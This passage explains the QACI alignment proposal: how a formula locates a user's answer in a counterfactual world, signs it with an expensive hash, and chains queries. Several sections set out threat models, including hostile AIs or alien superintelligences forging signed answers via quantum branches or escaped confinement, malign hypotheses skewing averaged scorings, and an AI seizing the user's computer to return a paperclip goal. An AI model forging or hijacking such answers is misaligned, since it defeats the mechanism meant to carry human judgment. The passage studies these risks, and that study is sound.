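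The change would also narrow the gap in the average. If only the past before the draw counted, a location that failed on the request would lose 1 per cent of its score, instead of the one part in 2 to the power of eight billion it loses now. If the draw did produce the request, the file would be useless for finding Cindy, and she would have to start again. The method covers only questions fixed in advance. The altered Cindys may write others later, and those would still depend on a coincidence or an edit.

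### Wrong or under-defined

Before the 2023 formalization appeared, Demski asked in the comments on Leake's narrative explanation how Leake thought about the "under-definedness" of counterfactuals. Demski worried that if counterfactuals are weird, the proposal will probably do something weird, since it has to rely on stranger and stranger ones. Leake replied that the counterfactuals might be defined wrongly but would not be under-defined, because the mathematics would still have one definite result even if it found the wrong blob or inserted the question in an unintended way.

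Demski worried that the mathematics itself might be bad, not just that an AI might guess its results badly. Demski suggested that the AI should keep some uncertainty about which definition of counterfactuals is correct and lean towards the kind of reasoning people would want it to use, just as its values should approximate theirs. Demski added that managing this uncertainty raises further complex questions. Leake doubted that this part of the system had to account for human intentions, and thought accuracy would be enough.

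Leake's first point holds for the finished formula. Once someone has fixed the universal machine, the physics and the time weights, each replacement has a definite score. But accuracy requires a fact about what the user would have answered, and it is not obvious that there is one. Pearl, Lewis and the backtrackers can agree on every fact about Cindy's room and still disagree about what she would have written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, substantively revised August 2025) still mentions "deep unanswered questions" about the subject.

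Loc already spreads its weight over many ways of making the replacement, which partly meets Demski's proposal. But it weights them by simplicity, speed and shared past, and none of these measures what people mean by "would have". Letting the altered Cindy choose the definition would be circular, because the formula needs a definition before it can reach her. The real Cindy could instead state her choice before the launch in an ordinary file, which can be read without a counterfactual.

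## Finding the user's answer in the altered world

After the insertion function replaces Cindy's random file with a request, the formula must find her reply. Leake and Persson define a query function that does this by using Loc again, this time to search the altered world for a file whose contents nobody knows in advance.

The query takes a world hypothesis α, the insertion function γ for the question, the background information ξ and a replacement question q′. It starts from γ(q′), the world-state in which Cindy's computer holds the request, and lets the physics of α spread weight over everything that can follow. In some of those later world-states, Cindy has read the request, worked for a week and saved a file. For every possible answer text π, the query measures how easily Loc can find a signed copy of π in that future:

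QACI(α, γ, ξ, q′)(π) = total weight of Loc(α, future of γ(q′), Sign(π, q′), ξ)

The result is a weighted set of answers. Leake keeps the whole set so that a user of the query can try the next answer if the first is unusable. A function called EvalMath evaluates each answer as a formula. It returns 3 for "1+2" and the empty set for "hello". Each answer that evaluates to a scoring of actions adds its weight to that scoring, and the other answers don't count.

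The factual world need not contain a signed answer. In the dialogue, the user looks at the file right after generating it and writes a recognizable answer only if the contents do not look random.

### What the signature does

Without a signature, the query would find answers even in blank disk space. A program could read a stretch of zeros and flip a few dozen bits to return a short formula, such as one that gives every action the same score, followed by padding. The program would pass the round-trip condition because its partner g can flip the same bits back. These trivial answers would far outweigh Cindy's careful answer, which might run to hundreds of pages.

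The signature makes even a trivial answer hard to produce:

Sign(π, k) = ExpensiveHash(π ∥ k) ∥ π

The symbol ∥ joins two bitstrings, and k is a seed, which the query sets to q′. A hash function turns an input of any length into a random-looking output of fixed length. Leake and Persson set that length at 2³¹ bits, about 268 megabytes, which leaves about 732 megabytes of a one-gigabyte file for the answer. They write that if this is too short, something is fundamentally wrong with the scheme and no manageable larger size would fix it.

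A program that produces a signed answer from a blank disk must either contain those two billion bits or calculate them. A program that contains them would have negligible weight, since each extra bit divides its weight by four. To prevent the calculation, Leake and Persson require the hash to take longer to compute than correct versions of f and g could run. The hash must also need too much computation for the AI, even with superintelligent tricks, but little enough that people can compute it outside the AI. For example, it could need a quantum computer while the AI runs only on classical ones. Different inputs should also rarely give the same output.

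The requirement on f and g is hard to meet because Loc has no time limit. Doubling a program's running time only halves its weight, so a hash that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps reduces a forging program's weight no more than fifty extra bits of text would. Even that penalty may vanish. If f has to write out the remainder τ for a universe like ours, with some 10⁸⁰ atoms, it already runs for more than 10⁸⁰ steps, and another 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) make no difference. A quantum hash could still work if a classical program needed something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to imitate it, which would reduce a forging program's weight as much as thousands of extra bits would. Nobody has specified such a hash. Leake lists the signature among the parts that need more work, and suggests requiring the search programs to be agents that are trying to find the blob in the intended way.

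The requirement on the AI can hold only while the AI stays confined. An AI that controls Cindy's hardware can compute anything that hardware can. Leake expects the AI's single action to build and launch a better AI, and nothing confines that successor to classical computers. Hash functions can also turn out weaker than their designers expected. Researchers broke MD5 and SHA-1, both once widely used, by finding different inputs with the same output, though this did not reduce the computation needed to evaluate either hash.

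Unlike an ordinary digital signature, this one has no secret key. The wording of the request is public, so anyone who can run the hash can sign anything. An earlier version in the dialogue mixed in a piece of information closely tied to our world. The final formula could do the same by adding the first observation to the seed, since the altered world still contains it. A distant civilization that knew nothing about Earth then couldn't prepare valid answers just by guessing the request.

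### The nearest answer and its weight

A valid signature shows that someone ran the hash, but not that Cindy did. Leake relies on timing to avoid forged answers. For each pair of programs, Loc keeps only the matching world-states with the most weight, which are usually the earliest. Leake hopes that signed answers soon after the question come mostly from the user, and that any AI able to forge them comes later.

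The formula achieves less than this, because the query runs Loc separately for each answer text. Loc therefore never compares Cindy's answer with a forged one that differs from it to find which came first. Only the time weights, which fall with the square of the elapsed time, put the forgery at a disadvantage. If Cindy answers after one week and a forger after ten years, her answer has an advantage of about 270,000 to one. The forger can roughly offset this by making its file describable with nine fewer bits of program text.

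It would help to compare all validly signed answers at once and keep the earliest for each pair of programs. A program that reads Cindy's answer folder would then ignore anything a forger put there later, but one that reads a place where only the forger writes would still return the forgery.

Rescaling the scorings for each question location then removes any penalty for an answer that is hard to find. Suppose two question locations are equally good, but Loc gives the answer a weight of one thousandth in the first and one millionth in the second. Without rescaling, the first would have a thousand times the influence. Leake wants users to be free to give answers that involve a lot of further computation, and hopes that finding the question is enough to select the right person.

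### Observations before and after the question

The two observations, μ₁ from before the question and μ₂ from after it, are meant to ensure that the question is the right one. Leake and Persson would include the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia in the first, and probably also a full explanation of the plan and a copy of a language model. The second would mostly repeat the first, with newer content.

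Loc first looks for μ₁ anywhere in the universe that begins with α. It then looks for both q and μ₂ in the future of the world-state where it found μ₁. The requirement that μ₂ come after q is a yes-or-no test. A combination passes if the question's world-state leads to that of μ₂ with more weight than the reverse, however small both weights are. The test also doesn't restrict when the answer appears, because μ₂ is in the factual world and the answer is in the altered one, which has its own later history. Only the preference for near matches favours an answer written before some AI takes over.

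Leake also considers making an observation a kind of lookup table that fetches pages from the internet when the AI consults them and never changes them afterwards. This would tie the formula to far more of our world than any stored copy could. But the AI would need an internet connection, which security concerns probably rule out.

### Answers that start new queries

One week is a short time to work out what a powerful AI should do, but the altered Cindy can give herself more. Her answer is a formula that receives q, both observations, α, γ and ξ, and it may contain another query. For example, its value could be whatever scoring results from asking "Second week, here are my notes", followed by the notes. Another Cindy then starts from the same moment, opens the file and reads the notes. Leake, writing as carado, explains that nobody fixes the number of rounds beforehand. Each Cindy decides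 whether to start one more query, several, or a different process.

Her formulas can also include calculations that no computer could finish, because the definition depends only on their value. She could ask whether a conjecture holds for every number up to 10¹⁰⁰ and have the result inserted into the next question. Leake describes this as giving the user a mathematical oracle.

The answer receives α, γ and ξ so that the next query does not have to find Cindy again. If 90 per cent of the weight is on correct question locations and each query draws a new location, a chain of a hundred queries would get every location right less than 3 times in 100,000. If the first location is passed down the chain instead, the figure stays at 90 per cent. The background information ξ also lets the search for each answer reuse the description of Cindy's computer. Each answer still needs its own search. If 99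 per cent of the weight goes to the right answer each time, a chain of a hundred gets every answer right about 37 per cent of the time.

A reader who questioned Leake about QACI doubted that such answers can have well-defined values. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The reader's example is a user who always writes "1 − QACI(α, q)", meaning one minus the value of this same answer. If values can only be 0 or 1, neither satisfies the formula. QACI allows scores between 0 and 1, so one half would satisfy it, but no value satisfies "0 if this answer's value is above 0, otherwise 1".

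The query in the 2023 formula avoids the problem because it only returns text, which EvalMath evaluates separately. The problem comes back if one Cindy's answer depends on what the next Cindy's answer evaluates to, because the language then has to contain its own EvalMath. Treating paradoxical answers as invalid would not be enough, because an answer could include a test of whether it is itself invalid.

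The reader suggested a separate version of QACI for each ordinal (the ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity). Answers at one level could evaluate only answers from lower levels, so every chain would have to end. A user at the first infinite level could choose any finite length for the chain, but later users could not extend it beyond that length. Leake did not reply to this objection in the thread.

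### Forged answers

Leake's post on blob location, *QACI*, proposed excluding an AI's fake intervals by looking only before the AI's first instance. The 2023 formula instead relies on the observations, the signature and the nearest match, which have the weaknesses described above.

Alien civilizations are harder to exclude by timing because they may be older than humanity. Leake expects most deliberate mislocations to come from alien superintelligences and from AIs on Earth, including some that QACI itself might produce. Leake and Persson offer two tentative responses. They hope the altered users will find a decision theory that lets them stop worrying about such agents. They also suggest that the formula might combine the scorings using Rose, a bargaining method that the researcher Diffractor designed to resist threats, instead of a plain average.

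A forger can also use quantum branches. Suppose the question file has only two bits and Cindy measures 10, which happens in a quarter of the branches. A distant civilization that measures two quantum bits also gets 10 in a quarter of the branches. If the civilization measures as many bits as Cindy does, a longer file lowers both fractions equally and gives her no advantage. A program can specify the same alien machine in every branch, so the forgery does not need the eight-billion-bit address that a chance copy within one branch would need. Aliens in our universe also do not have to forge μ₁, because Loc searches the whole universe.

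Leake lists this as unsolved and asks for help from someone who understands physics better. One partial remedy would be to include q in μ₂ and search for μ₂ only in the future of the question's world-state. The aliens' copy would then carry much weight only in branches where Cindy had drawn the same file. For a two-bit file, that happens in one branch in sixteen, compared with one in four for Cindy alone, and for a gigabyte file the gap is enormous.

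The reader who raised the self-reference problem also objected to averaging. Suppose that 5 per cent of the weight falls on world hypotheses whose answers come from malign agents. If the AI averages all the scorings, those agents influence whatever it does. If it follows only one hypothesis, drawn at random, it has a 95 per cent chance of escaping their influence. The reader was unsure which approach is safer and got no reply on this point either. Earlier in the exchange, carado had defended averaging, arguing that the AI should choose what is best given all its uncertainty rather than first settle on one guess about the user.

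How much the malign agents gain depends on how sharply the good scorings distinguish between actions. Scores lie between 0 and 1. If the malign 5 per cent give their favourite action a 1 and everything else a 0, that action wins only if the other 95 per cent rate it within about 0.053 of their own favourite. Averaging therefore protects a user who gives disasters a 0 and good outcomes a 1, whereas drawing one scoring at random would still let the malign agents choose the action one time in twenty. But if the good scorings put every action between 0.50 and 0.55, the malign agents' favourite wins under averaging. Leake has considered giving extreme ratings less weight, which would restrain malign scorings but also weaken a good user's warnings.

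### Trouble during the week

Even if the formula finds Cindy's own computer, someone might launch a hostile superintelligence in the altered interval before she answers. Leake lists this as an open problem. A signature does not help, because an AI that takes over Cindy's computer can sign any answer.

Repeated queries increase the danger. If each altered week carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of such a launch, ten million queries will almost certainly include at least one. But the weeks all begin from nearly the same state, so the chances are not really independent, and the total risk may be much smaller if nobody is close to building such an AI. A commenter on Leake's narrative explanation imagined an AI that works out where it is and returns "make as many paperclips as possible" as the answer. Leake replied that one has to hope this never happens, and thought that having many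 Cindys check each other's work would probably fail, since the AI could hack them as well.

Ordinary accidents are easier to handle, and Leake does not list them as unsolved. A truck might hit Cindy, or she might drop a cup on the keyboard and type rubbish. If the truck hits her in 1 per cent of the branches, those branches contain no signed answer from her, and the rescaling gives their weight to the others. EvalMath discards rubbish unless it happens to be a valid formula.

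For longer chains, Leake proposes a network of queries in which later Cindys notice when an answer is missing or garbled and continue with the others. In reply to the same commenter, Leake suggested putting a thousand slightly different questions to a thousand Cindys at each step. If each failed independently 1 per cent of the time, three would all fail only once in a million. But the failures may not be independent, because a truck already on its way when the interval began could hit all of the Cindys. The network also can't protect the first query, because there is no earlier Cindy to set it up.

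The altered Cindy may also realize that she exists only inside a calculation. One character in the dialogue worries that this could drive her mad. Another replies that some people understand the idea well enough to act sensibly anyway, and claims to be one of them. The designers would have to choose such a person as the user.

### QACI 2

In the exchange about self-reference and averaging, carado mentioned a possible "QACI 2" that would not use the random file and would instead locate the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. An attacker would then gain nothing by forging the file, but the formula would need some other object to hold the replaced question.

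No such version seems to have appeared. In a later comment on *The case for more alignment target analysis (ATA)*, Leake wrote that there had been some work on a QACI2 before ESP, another proposal that in Leake's opinion superseded it. ESP appears to be the Epistemic State prior of *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*. That post raises the concern that "demons", meaning malign hypotheses, could dominate the distributions that describe the user, however many constraints one adds. The aim is to find a prior that does not weight hypotheses by the programs that produce them, as QACI's simplicity prior does.
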